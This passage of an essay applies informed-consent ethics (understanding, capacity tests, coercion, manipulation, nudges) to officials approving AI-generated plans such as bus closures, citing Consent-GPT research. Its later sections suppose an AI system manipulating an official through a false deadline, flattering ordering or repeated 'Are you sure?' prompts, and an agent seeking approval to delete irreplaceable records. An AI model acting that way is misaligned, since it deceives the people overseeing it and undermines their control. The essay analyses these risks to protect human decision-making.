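Millum and Bromwich describe a fictional patient, Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer and few treatments left to try. His oncologist, Dr Llewellyn, offers him a place in an early trial of an experimental vaccine. She gives him a clear form, talks him through the main points and leaves time for questions. He is very unlikely to benefit, but he happily agrees. A week later, after the first injection, she asks if he is worried about the risks. He replies, "I'm sure this is safe," and his reason is that she is a doctor.

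### Is Miguel's consent valid?

The traditional argument that Miguel's consent is invalid has two premises. Consent is valid only if the person understands the relevant facts, and Miguel does not understand one of them, that the injection is risky. Nobody disputes the premise about Miguel, so the debate is about whether valid consent requires this much understanding.

Faden and Beauchamp require substantial understanding, which is less than complete but covers the facts that would matter to the person deciding. A perfect explanation is not enough if it leaves the patient confused. Beauchamp's later list of the elements of consent, published in Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent*, also requires the patient to understand the doctor's recommendation. Miguel doesn't meet this requirement either, because he mistakes an invitation to join an experiment for medical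 advice.

Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, replies that this requirement would shut down many otherwise ethical trials, because the therapeutic misconception is so common. He thinks the traditional view treats an ideal as a minimum standard and wrongly makes investigators responsible for everything participants fail to understand. As Dougherty explains in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Sreenivasan asks researchers only to take "reasonable steps" to inform people. Participants need to know what consenting means and roughly what will happen to them, such as injections. On this view, Miguel's consent is valid because he knows both.

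The weakness of this argument is that the trials might really be unethical. Sreenivasan answers that a participant who misjudges the risks is still protected if independent reviewers have found the trial to be a good medical bet for its participants. This may be true of some trials, but it doesn't help Miguel much, because his trial will probably not benefit him. *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, a reply to Sreenivasan, rejects his argument and disputes the set of trials it relies on. Miller and Wertheimer, who developed the fair-transaction view, think the understanding needed should depend on the trial's risks and benefits, according to PRIM&R's *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*. Their reason is that a strict rule can unfairly exclude people from research that would be good for them.

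Experts find it hard to stick to the traditional view when they see what it implies. Millum and Bromwich describe a study in which a panel agreed on the facts that people must understand before giving samples to a biobank, a store of tissue for future research. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants failed to understand at least one of these facts, even after review and retesting. For several of the facts, more than 30 percent of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who had not understood them.

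Millum and Bromwich also have an argument that does not depend on how many trials would stop. Suppose a drug has four risks, A, B, C and D. In one case, the researcher knows only about A and B. She discloses them, adds that there may be unknown risks, and the participant agrees. His consent seems valid. In another case, she also knows about C but does not tell him, and his consent seems invalid. He understands the same things in both cases, so his understanding cannot explain the difference. They conclude that disclosure matters because a researcher who hides a relevant fact takes illegitimate control of the decision. Miguel's consent is therefore valid, because Dr Llewellyn hid nothing from him and so did not control his decision, and he knew that he was agreeing to injections.

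This argument shows that disclosure has a purpose beyond producing understanding, but it is less convincing as a defence of Miguel's consent. The participant in the example knows that there may be other risks, so he lacks some information but believes nothing false, whereas Miguel believes that a risky injection is safe. One could accept all of Millum and Bromwich's argument about hidden risks and still think that a false belief like Miguel's invalidates consent.

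Arnon Keren and Ori Lev take roughly this position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that consent can remain valid if patients know that they understand poorly and withhold judgment accordingly. Keren and Lev could accept Miguel's consent if he had said, "I didn't follow the part about the risks, so I don't know how safe this is, but I want to go ahead." The philosopher Villiger reaches a similar conclusion about patients who choose a treatment knowing they cannot fully grasp it. A severely depressed patient cannot imagine a psychedelic experience beforehand, but she can know that her present condition is unbearable and that the therapy has helped many others. Neither argument supports the consent Miguel actually gave, because he thinks he understands.

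The table compares three versions of Miguel. In each of them, Dr Llewellyn has explained the trial clearly.

| View | He thinks the injection is safe | He knows he didn't follow the risks | He thinks it is only a blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Sreenivasan; Millum and Bromwich | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Keren and Lev | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |

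*Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* goes further than any of them and argues that neither false beliefs nor ignorance make a decision less autonomous. Dougherty is more demanding and holds that consent is invalid if it results from the person not being in a good enough position to decide, so it matters whether a mistake changed the decision. Miguel is dying and has few options, so he might well have agreed even if he had understood the risks. In that case, his consent did not result from his mistake.

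Keren and Lev's position seems the most useful for AI-shaped decisions. Officials will often have to approve things they only partly understand, and a rule that invalidated all such approvals would invalidate most of what governments do. But an official who knows she can't assess a forecast can ask for a second opinion or a trial period. If she wrongly thinks she has assessed it, she has no reason to do either. The position is hard to apply in practice because people are bad judges of their own understanding.

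### How much people understand

Tam, Huy, Thoa and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, searched for every study up to October 2013 that had tested what trial participants understood. Kaye (2020), in *Why 'understanding' of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research*, reports that their review covered 103 studies and that about 60 to 70 percent of participants understood their trial's purpose, risks and confidentiality rules, the alternatives, and the fact that it compared treatments. Kaye also cites a review of surgery and clinical trials in which only about half understood the components of consent. A more recent review of patients' comprehension, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), also describes understanding of the basic components as limited.

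These figures may overstate what participants understand, because many researchers use multiple-choice tests. An article in Applied Clinical Trials points out that someone who knows nothing will get about a third of the answers right by guessing if each question has three options. If 65 percent answer such a question correctly, and everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses, only about 48 percent know it. Multiple-choice tests also measure whether people recognise the right answer, which is easier than explaining it themselves.

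Shorter forms are an obvious remedy. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms* (Matsui, Lie and colleagues, 2012) tested them on people deciding whether to join a real genetic study in Japan. The trial randomly assigned 17 small districts to receive either a standard form (11 pages, 10,459 characters) or a short one (5 pages, 3,602 characters) by post before a health check-up. At the check-up, a researcher also explained the study briefly. The team then questioned the 336 people who agreed to take part.

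The short form made little difference. About 72 percent of those who attended the check-up consented after the short form and 73 percent after the standard one. Among people who had read at least half of their form, those with the short version were more likely to know that their names would not become public (99 against 90 percent), but less likely to know that they might receive individual results (84 against 96 percent). Only 35 percent of short-form readers and 45 percent of standard-form readers knew that their personal information might leak despite the researchers' intentions, both below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

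About a third of the participants in each group had read none of the form, which helps explain why its length mattered so little. The comparison included only 168 people who had read at least half of the form, so it could have missed modest differences. It also left out everyone who refused to join. Still, it gives no reason to expect that cutting a briefing from eleven pages to five will make an official understand it.

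Matsui and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own understanding, and these ratings did not correlate with correct answers on any of the key issues. When a user ticks "I have read and understood" on an approval screen, the organisation therefore learns little beyond what the user is willing to claim. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study from 2026, also notes that patients often recall only a small part of what doctors tell them and that their understanding is frequently overestimated.

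### Testing understanding

In *Reimagining Informed Consent*, Koch (2024) argues that American courts should require that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives, as well as that doctors disclose them. Koch says the current rules lead doctors to disclose too much to protect themselves, and cites a study of more than 3,500 clinical decisions in which only 9 percent met the criteria for informed decision-making.

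Courts would have trouble finding out what a patient understood months or years earlier. An injured patient may sincerely but wrongly remember having been confused, so a doctor would need evidence from the time of the decision.

Teach-back, which Koch lists as "repeat-back" among techniques for ensuring comprehension, could provide it. The doctor explains the treatment, asks the patient to restate it in his own words, corrects any mistakes and asks again. This avoids the guessing problem of multiple-choice tests and catches errors before anyone acts on them. But the biobank study suggests repeated checking has limits, since a third of potential participants still didn't understand everything after review and retesting.

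Teach-back can also miss the therapeutic misconception. Miguel could recite every risk and still think his doctor would never give him anything dangerous. Dr Llewellyn would learn more by asking him why the researchers were running the trial, or what he thought would happen to him if he said no. For the bus plan, a useful question might be "Who will have the most trouble getting to hospital in March?" An official who has only memorised the briefing will struggle to answer it.

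### Language models as consent aids

Several researchers have proposed using language models in medical consent because the models can answer questions at any hour, rephrase difficult sentences repeatedly and translate them into the patient's own language. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) describes proposals under which a system called Consent-GPT would take over part of the consent conversation before surgery. In the modest versions it would only supply information and answer questions, while in the most ambitious it would also assess whether the patient has understood and record the final decision.

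The human consent process that a language model would partly replace is often poor. Surgeons frequently delegate consent conversations to junior doctors who may not know the procedure well, sometimes on the morning of the operation. In a survey of 550 British surgeons, nearly half finished the conversation in ten minutes or less. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* reviews early trials of language models, which found good patient engagement and satisfaction, with some evidence of better understanding. In one trial, patients completed the consent process 11 days faster with a language model than with humans alone. Speed and satisfaction are weak evidence of understanding, though, since a patient may be satisfied with an explanation he has misunderstood. A model can also produce false statements that sound confident, so a clinician would still have to check its output.

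In the study's main experiment, which measured public attitudes, the researchers showed 376 British adults a conversation in which a patient called Robin learns about gallbladder surgery and agrees to it. They told some participants that Robin had spoken to the surgeon, others to a junior doctor, and others to Consent-GPT. The conversation was identical each time, and GPT-4 had written all of it. In every version the surgeon remained responsible for the operation.

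| | Surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| Agreed that they would be satisfied with the process | 97% | 93% | 60% |
| Support for suing over a complication Robin was told about (median, 0–100) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Support for suing over a complication Robin was not told about (median, 0–100) | 75 | 71 | 81 |

Most participants accepted consent through an AI system as valid, although far fewer would have been happy with it. They cared much more about whether anyone had mentioned the complication than about who or what had mentioned it. Consent-GPT scored lower than the doctors even though participants knew that Robin could use it for two weeks but had only ten minutes with either doctor.

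The experiment measured what onlookers thought of Robin's consent. It could not test his understanding, because he is fictional. The low satisfaction score is still relevant to comprehension, because patients who dislike a system may ask it fewer questions. One participant suggested that a doctor in the room could have read Robin's body language and prompted him to ask more questions.

### When nobody can check the reasoning

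These tests require somebody who knows the right answers. But suppose a system recommends closing the six bus routes after an analysis that no human planner can follow. Whether the official could still understand the recommendation depends on what she has to understand about it: its consequences, the method behind it, or the limits of her own grasp of it.

She can understand the consequences the system predicts. The briefing can state in plain words which riders will lose their bus, how far they will have to walk and how hard it would be to reopen a route. Understanding these consequences is often enough for consent. John Scott, in a thesis on autonomy and consent, argues that a patient who understands only the purpose of a procedure can still decide autonomously, and so should not have to understand how doctors perform it. Patients agree to general anaesthesia every day without knowing how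 it works.

But those patients can rely on the drugs' record, because anaesthetists have used them on millions of people. If the system's forecasts have proved accurate after fifty earlier closures, the official can likewise ignore its method. If the plan is unlike anything the city has tried, the reasoning may be the only ground for believing the forecast, and nobody can check it. The official then understands what the system predicts without knowing whether to believe it. The city might do better to close one route for three months and count the missed appointments than to ask for a longer explanation.

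Knowing the limits of one's understanding matters most in such a case. An official who writes "I could not assess the forecast and am relying on its past record" has a more accurate view of her own decision than one who read a fluent summary and felt convinced. On Keren and Lev's view, her approval has some standing. But on Dougherty's account, a person can be in too poor a position to consent even when the other party has given all the help it could. The approval may therefore be invalid even if the vendor is blameless for failing to explain what nobody can explain.

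Institutions could ask approvers directly about the limits of their understanding. *The Right to Know*, which concerns unexpected health findings in research, proposes a form of "metaconsent" in which participants explicitly accept in advance that they may receive information they will misunderstand. A city could similarly require officials to state whether they are approving a bus plan they cannot evaluate, and why. This requirement would achieve little if officials treated it as a formality, and bus riders might fairly object that they never accepted the officials' ignorance.

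### When the system explains its own proposal

A patient who doubts a surgeon's account of a proposed operation can take the scans to another surgeon for a fresh opinion. An official, however, may get the plan, the explanation and the answers to all her questions from one AI system. In the ambitious versions of Consent-GPT, the same system would also test comprehension.

Errors are hard to catch when the same system writes the briefing and tests the official's understanding of it, even if the system has no tendency to favour its own plans. Suppose it has missed the fact that a dialysis clinic is moving to route 14. It will write in the briefing that few patients use the route. The official will repeat this in a teach-back exercise, and the system will mark her answer correct. She will have understood the briefing but still be wrong about how the closures would affect patients.

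The presentation can also steer the official without any false statement. Kaye notes that people react differently to the same medical information when it describes survival instead of death, or relative instead of absolute effects. If a system reports "94 percent of riders unaffected" instead of "6 percent lose their bus", the official gets the same information but may well find the plan easier to approve.

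A second AI system could write the explanation, but it might repeat the mistake if it relied on the same data. It would help more if the comprehension questions came from someone with other sources of information, such as a driver on route 14, who would probably know about the clinic.

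## Capacity to decide

Miguel misjudged the risks of his trial, but he could probably have understood them if he had thought harder about what his doctor told him. Some patients could not understand the risks however well someone explained them. They lack the capacity to decide, so they cannot give valid consent, and somebody else usually decides for them. Doctors and courts therefore need a test that distinguishes patients who lack capacity from patients they merely disagree with.

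### The four abilities

The most widely used account of capacity comes from Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum. Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of decisional capacity*, list the four abilities it requires:

- Understanding is grasping the information relevant to the decision.
- Appreciation is applying that information to one's own situation, which includes acknowledging one's illness and the possible treatments.
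- Reasoning is weighing the options and their consequences in a logically consistent way.
- Expressing a choice is telling others what one has decided.

A person can understand the facts, reason from their beliefs and express a choice, but still lack appreciation. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, a systematic review, discusses John Smith, a depressed patient who could state the medical facts but could not apply them to himself. A similar patient with pneumonia might explain that antibiotics cure most people and that he may die without them. He might then compare the options and clearly refuse treatment because he believes medicine could not possibly work on someone as worthless as him.

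Some critics find the list too intellectual because it leaves out values and emotions. A patient whose illness has changed what she cares about might show all four abilities and still make a choice that would horrify her once she recovered.

### The MacCAT-T interview

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) is a structured interview that tests the four abilities. It usually takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*. The interviewer tells the patient about their own illness, the recommended treatment and the alternatives, with the risks and benefits of each. The interviewer then asks questions and scores each answer 2 if adequate, 1 if partly adequate and 0 if inadequate.

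| Ability | What the patient has to do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Explain the illness, the treatment and its risks and benefits in their own words | 0–6 |
| Appreciation | Say whether they accept that they have the illness and that treatment might help them | 0–4 |
| Reasoning | Compare the options and explain how each would affect their life | 0–8 |
| Expressing a choice | State a decision | 0–2 |

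*Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* points out that the manual gives no total score and no pass mark. A total could mislead, because the man with pneumonia would score well overall. But without a pass mark, two doctors can agree that a patient scored 3 out of 6 for understanding and still disagree about whether she may decide.

*The MacCAT-T* (1997), the original study, reports interviews with 40 people recently hospitalised with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 40 matched people without mental illness. The patients did worse on average in understanding and reasoning, but many did as well as the comparison group, so a diagnosis is a poor guide to whether someone can decide.

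Different raters gave very similar scores. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the University of Western Ontario's *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly* lists 0.99 for understanding, 0.97 for expressing a choice, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation. Agreement was lowest for appreciation, probably because the rater has to judge whether a patient's doubts about a treatment are delusional or merely pessimistic.

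Raters can agree and still be wrong, and there is no undisputed measure of capacity to check their scores against. Kupsch and colleagues reviewed 23 instruments for assessing capacity and found weaknesses in how researchers had tested most of them. Some researchers had compared their instrument with expert opinion, and others with a general test of mental functioning that is unsuitable for assessing capacity.

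Low scores are also common among people whose right to decide nobody questions. Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, interviewed 56 German patients who had consented to treatment but not yet started it. The patients averaged 3.33 out of 6 for understanding and 4.84 out of 8 for reasoning, but 3.46 out of 4 for appreciation. Many did not know whether their cancer was curable, and hardly any mentioned that they could choose to have only their symptoms treated. About half had significant symptoms of anxiety, but neither anxiety nor depression was significantly associated with the scores.

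Sommerlatte and colleagues were right not to treat the low scores as findings of incapacity. The interview measures how well someone performed on one occasion. A patient may score 3 because she cannot understand her illness, or because nobody has explained it well.

### The test in English law

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs most decisions about health and welfare. Under its opening principles, everyone must be assumed to have capacity unless shown to lack it. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because they make an unwise decision, or before all practicable steps to help them decide have failed. The government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* describe a right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions". In the UK Supreme Court case *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), which considered the Act, Lord Stephens said that people can learn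 from suffering the consequences of unwise decisions, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v JB*.

The protection of unwise decisions reflects a choice made in the 1990s by the Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law. Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin (2023), in *Risk and Capacity*, describe the three kinds of test it considered. A status test depends on what category a person belongs to, an outcome test on whether the assessor approves of the decision, and a functional test on whether the person can do what deciding requires. The Commission rejected outcome tests, and Parliament adopted a functional one.

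The first of the two questions an assessor has to answer is whether the person can make the decision. A person cannot make it if they are unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The standard is fairly low, because the information can be explained in simple language or pictures, and the person only has to remember it for a short time.

This list resembles Grisso and Appelbaum's. The drafters deliberately left out the word "appreciation", but judges have brought the idea back. *Broad concepts and messy realities* analyses the reasons that judges and expert witnesses gave in 131 judgments between 2008 and 2018. The largest group of reasons concerned appreciation, according to *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*. The man with pneumonia would probably fail the English test because he cannot use or weigh what he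 knows about antibiotics.

The second question is whether the inability comes from an impairment of the person's mind or brain, or from a disturbance in how it works. The official commentary mentions psychiatric illness, learning disability, dementia, brain damage and toxic confusional states. The impairment may be temporary, but it has to cause the inability. Mondaq's *Lack of capacity to engage in sexual relations* reports that *JB* requires a "clear, causative nexus" between the two. In a later case concerning a person known as ZX, the Court of Appeal overturned a finding of incapacity because the lower court had used the wrong test.

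Capacity is specific to a decision because decisions differ in difficulty. A woman with mild dementia may be able to choose where to live but not whether to sell her shares. Capacity is also specific to a time because people's abilities fluctuate. A man who is delirious with fever on Monday may be able to discuss surgery on Wednesday, so a doctor who assessed him on Monday has to assess him again.

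### The sliding scale

Suppose Walter has a dangerous infection that a safe antibiotic would cure, and he is mildly confused. It seems fine to let him accept the drug, but more worrying to let him refuse it. In *Deciding for Others*, Buchanan and Brock (1986) defended this intuition by arguing that the standard of competence should rise with the expected harm of the patient's choice. A doctor can err by overriding a patient who is able to decide or by failing to protect one who isn't. The second error becomes worse as the danger grows, so the doctor should require more ability. Lord Donaldson stated a similar rule in a 1992 English judgment: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

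If Walter's abilities rate 5 out of 10, and the standard is 3 for a low-risk choice and 7 for a high-risk one, he is competent to accept the antibiotic but not to refuse it. Berens and Kim (2022) reviewed 41 publications in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* and found that this is the objection critics raise most often. The bioethicist Mark Wicclair pointed out that choosing between treatment and no treatment requires understanding the consequences of both. It is therefore odd to claim that Walter understands them well enough to accept treatment but not to refuse it. His consent also loses much of its meaning if the doctor would have ignored a refusal.

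Buchanan and Brock accepted that a patient may be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it. They argued that doctors' recommendations are usually in patients' interests, so refusing one raises a doubt about the patient's competence that accepting it does not. Brock later added that accepting and refusing involve different reasoning, because the reasoning leads to different choices. This doesn't help much, since Walter must be able to weigh the options before he knows which he will choose.

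A better reply separates the decision to investigate capacity from the standard the patient must meet. Walter's refusal gives the doctor a reason to check his capacity, while his acceptance might not. But if the check shows that he can't weigh the options, he lacked the capacity to accept as well as to refuse. Graber (2021) likewise argues in *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* that risk affects the evidence for capacity and not capacity itself. Of the publications that Berens and Kim reviewed, 22 supported a variable standard, 12 supported only a variable amount of evidence, and 7 supported neither.

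Elyn Saks, a legal scholar, raised a different problem by asking who decides what counts as harm. A doctor thinks that refusing a blood transfusion is the dangerous choice, but a patient who believes that a transfusion would damn her thinks that accepting it is. If the doctor's view of harm determines how strict the capacity test is, the patient faces a stricter test because of her religion.

According to Shipsides and colleagues, neither the standard for capacity nor the evidence required to meet it now varies with risk in English law. Courts decide capacity on the balance of probabilities, however serious the consequences. Risk matters indirectly, because a person must understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. Someone recovering from a head injury might have the capacity to invest a small part of his savings. To invest nearly everything he owns, he would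 also have to understand what his future care will cost and how he would pay for it if he lost the money. Walter would face the same test whether he accepted or refused, since he has to understand both outcomes.

This solution works less well when a decision is dangerous but easy to understand, as when a patient is told "You will die without this." For such cases, Shipsides and colleagues describe a third response to risk, which is to put more time and effort into the assessment. In *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights criticised doctors who accepted a patient's refusals of life-saving treatment at face value although he showed symptoms of a mental disorder. In *Traskunova v Russia* (2022), it criticised doctors for accepting a mentally ill woman's consent to a second clinical trial without properly assessing her, after her illness had worsened during the first.

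Traskunova is the more useful case for AI. Doctors look hardest at refusals because the option they recommend is often the safer one. But if an AI agent asks permission to delete the city's only copy of its passenger records, refusing would do little harm, while approving could do permanent damage. The city should therefore check an approval more carefully than a refusal, yet many organisations would be tempted to let an official approve with one click and require a written explanation only for a refusal.

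### Healthy adults who cannot follow the plan

Now suppose the official is in perfect health but cannot follow the AI system's model of how many people will ride each bus, even after several explanations. The Mental Capacity Act covers people's personal affairs, not the powers of a public office, but she clearly has capacity under its test. She may well understand the plan in simple terms, which is all the Act would require. Even if she doesn't, the cause is not an impairment of her mind or brain.

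This rule is justified because a finding of incapacity transfers the decision to someone else, who must act in the person's best interests. If failing to follow an expert were enough for that finding, most patients would lose the right to refuse surgery, and the decision would pass to the experts. In the bus case, the AI system that the official couldn't follow would be the obvious candidate to take over her decision.

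But under the law a person either has capacity or lacks it, and the official's problem lies between the two. Everyone depends on experts, and that is usually fine. She has capacity whether she relies on the ridership model because it has been right about similar routes or because she has no idea how to question it. She can even fail at something like appreciation without being ill. For example, she may know that forecasts for hospital routes are often 30 percent out and still treat the one in front of her as exact.

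*Ditching decision making capacity* argues for dropping the concept of capacity altogether. On the standard account, which it criticises, people either have capacity or don't, and having it gives them the authority to decide. Some other critics of the sliding scale keep the concept but separate ability from authority. This separation suits the official's case, because the city can leave the decision with her, admit that she cannot judge the model, and pay an independent planner to help her, all without declaring that she lacks capacity.

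Most organisations decide who may approve what by job title, which is a status test. A functional test would check whether the official can judge this kind of plan. The city could occasionally include an error in a practice briefing, such as a forecast that a route will gain passengers after it closes, and see whether she notices. Missing the error would be a reason to give her training or help. The city should not judge her by how often she agrees with the AI system, because that would be an outcome test.

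### Tiredness, overload and lost skill

An official who could normally judge the bus plan may be unable to do so at the end of a sixteen-hour shift. The Act covers temporary disturbances of the mind, so extreme exhaustion might qualify, though ordinary tiredness probably would not. If the plan can wait and she would be able to decide tomorrow, the city should ask her then and need not settle whether her exhaustion qualifies. The duty to take all practicable steps before finding someone incapable also supports waiting.

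Overload is harder to detect. If an AI system sends the official forty requests in an hour, she may be able to judge any one of them but not all forty. An assessor who tested her on a single request would find nothing wrong. To fix this, the city has to send her fewer requests or give her more time.

Lost skill is worse, because neither rest nor a lighter workload brings it back. Suppose she planned bus routes herself for ten years and has spent the last five approving the system's plans. She may no longer notice that a timetable leaves drivers too little time to turn round. She may also be unaware that she has lost the skill, and everyone else will trust her old qualifications. The city could have her plan a route without the system every few months and compare her work with a colleague's. This takes time, but if all the planners lose the skill, the city will have nobody to make the comparison.

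### Support from an AI system

Supported decision-making means helping a person make their own decision instead of making it for them. The explanatory notes to the Mental Capacity Act suggest finding a comfortable place to talk, or bringing in an expert to help the person express their views. A person who can decide with help has the capacity to decide, so a man who understands an operation only when a nurse draws it for him can consent to it.

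By the same reasoning, an official who can judge the bus plan only with an AI assistant's help can still judge it, at least while she has the assistant. The assistant could turn the tables into maps, remind her of what she read an hour ago, and work out what happens to a particular passenger on a particular morning. This is much like what a good human supporter does, and an assistant could do it for every decision.

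An assistant can easily go from helping her decide to deciding for her. Suppose she cares about both cost and wheelchair access. An assistant that asks which matters more to her, and shows how each plan would affect both, is supporting her. But if she has no preference yet, the assistant might draft a paragraph explaining why she prefers the second plan. If she signs it because it sounds sensible, the assistant has supplied her preference rather than helped her express it.

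The city should at least keep the assistant separate from the system that proposed the plan, and let the official choose which assistant she uses. It could also run a practice exercise in which the assistant presents the same facts but favours a different plan each time. If she approves whichever plan the assistant favours, she isn't judging the plans, even with its support. A single change of mind would prove little, since a good argument should sometimes persuade her.

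## Coercion, manipulation and acceptable influence

An official can know the facts about a bus plan, understand them and be able to judge them, and still approve the plan because someone pushed her into it. Her consent also has to be voluntary, which means free from other people's control, but not necessarily from their influence. A surgeon who convinces a patient with good evidence has a strong influence on him, but the patient's consent is no less voluntary.

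### From persuasion to coercion

Faden and Beauchamp, with Nancy King, placed influences on a range by how much they control a person. Persuasion, which gives someone reasons to weigh for himself, is at one end, and coercion is at the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers define coercion roughly as threatening that a person who refuses will end up much worse off than she is now or ought to be. Medical ethics has a stricter standard, under which even a threat of slight pain invalidates consent.

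Manipulation lies between the two, and can be more or less controlling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Faden, Beauchamp and King's example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he should take it, but does so to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could refuse, but would find it awkward.

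Some threats are only implied. Suppose a doctor asks her patient to join a trial she runs, and he fears she will treat him less well if he declines. If his fear is well founded, or she caused it on purpose, the usual view is that his consent is invalid. Many people say the same even if she did nothing to cause the fear, because he depends on her and cannot rule out worse treatment. An official might be in a similar position if a dashboard showed her manager how often she overruled the AI system. She might approve a plan she doubted to protect her job, even if the manager never looked at the dashboard.

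An offer can also be so attractive that it stops people thinking clearly. Bioethicists call this undue inducement, and a typical example is offering cash or airline tickets for a kidney. Accepting a very good offer is rational, so the worry is only that the person will focus on the reward and fail to weigh the risks. Philosophers who have examined the idea tend to think this happens less often than practitioners fear.

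Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, describes a buyer who offers £1 million for a sofa to someone who badly needs the money for a mortgage. The owner could hardly refuse, but the consent is valid. If the buyer instead threatens to beat the owner up, the consent is invalid, even if the owner is brave and finds the threat easier to resist than the money.

A patient may also have only one decent option. Suppose a poor man can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial that provides it free. Some people think his consent is involuntary because his alternative is death. But by that reasoning, a rich woman who must take an unpleasant drug to survive could not consent to it either, and doctors would have to withhold it. One reply is that the man's lack of options comes from injustice, while hers comes only from disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers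 with an example from the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, where American military doctors amputated legs to save lives. They were right to do so with the patients' consent, even if negligent builders were partly to blame for the injuries.

The philosophers Miller and Wertheimer, who proposed the fair-transaction view, suggest that a lack of options makes consent involuntary only if the offer itself unfairly removes options. A robber who says "your money or your life" does this, because the victim had both before, but the trial does not, because the man already had no way to get the drug. This seems right, although the trial would be easier to defend if the researchers gave him the drug whether or not he joined.

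An official who sees only one workable bus plan can still approve it voluntarily if the city cannot afford anything else. But if the vendor set the system to leave out affordable alternatives, the vendor has taken options away from her, even though the briefing would look the same.

### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Suppose an AI system recommends a plan that the official doubts. It could influence her in at least three ways:

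- It lists the plan first and describes it in the most flattering terms, and she does not notice the effect this has on her.
- It tells her that the funding expires on Friday, when she really has another month.
- It asks "Are you sure?" every time she tries to reject the plan, until she gives in.

Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, for example, define it as hidden influence, which the person is not aware of and could not easily notice. This definition covers the flattering list and the false deadline, but not the repeated question, because the person notices it.

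Others treat manipulation as trickery that gives a person a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention, as Iago does to Othello. The false deadline is a clear case. The flattering list might be one too, if it makes her focus too much on minor benefits. But the repeated question may not fit this account, since it may leave all her beliefs true and her emotions reasonable. The pressure account fits the repeated question and the displeased doctor, but not the false deadline or the flattering list.

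Manipulation can be defined to include both trickery and pressure, but critics object that this does not explain what the two have in common. Most accounts also assume that somebody intends the influence, which is harder to establish when it comes from an AI system. A city can forbid false deadlines and repeated confirmation boxes without a complete theory of manipulation. It is harder to decide whether to allow influences that are not obviously wrong, such as the order of a list.

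### Nudges

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the word "nudge" for a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to improve people's choices. A surgeon who says an operation has a 90 percent chance of success, instead of a 10 percent chance of failure, nudges the patient to agree.

Some defenders of nudges argue that the surgeon has to present the figure one way or the other, so choosing deliberately cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not give Jones the right to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a briefing has to list some bus plan first, but this does not justify putting a plan first to sell it. The designer could randomise the order instead.

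Most writers accept some nudges and reject others. Kiener finds three tests in their work:

- Transparency requires, on one common version, that a watchful person could notice the nudge.
- Easy resistibility requires that the person could go against it without unusual willpower or psychological skill.
- Rationality requires that the nudge neither makes the person's way of deciding unreliable nor exploits an existing irrationality.

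Philosophers developed these tests mainly for public policy. Kiener asks whether they also show when a patient's consent is voluntary, and describes two cases where he thinks they fail.

Betty has early cervical cancer, which surgery would almost certainly cure. She refuses it because she feels well and because racial prejudice stops her trusting her Black doctor. This much is based on a real case. Kiener then imagines that Betty considers white men from her religious community almost infallible. Her doctor asks a nurse who fits this description to tell her only that she should take the evidence seriously. Betty does so, realises how stubborn she has been, and chooses surgery because of the evidence.

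Alan says publicly that people have a duty to volunteer for medical research, but he has never done so. Carl, a researcher with a grudge against him, secretly arranges for them both to appear on live television, where he asks Alan to join a trial. Alan is an experienced interviewee who sees exactly what Carl is doing and could easily dodge the question. But he is tired and does not want to displease Carl again, so he says yes.

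| | Betty | Alan |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent? | No | Yes |
| Easy to resist? | No | Yes |
| Rational way of deciding? | No | Yes |
| Valid consent, according to Kiener? | Yes | No |

Kiener is convincing about Betty. The nurse got her to look at the evidence, but the evidence led her to choose surgery. Kiener accepts that her consent might have been invalid if she had simply deferred to the nurse. Alan's case is less clear. Carl behaved badly, but one could argue that Alan still consented, because he saw the trap and could easily have escaped it. Kiener replies that researchers have a special duty not to sabotage the decisions of the people they recruit. He admits that the same tactics might leave consent valid in some settings outside medicine.

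### Could the doctor justify the nudge to the patient?

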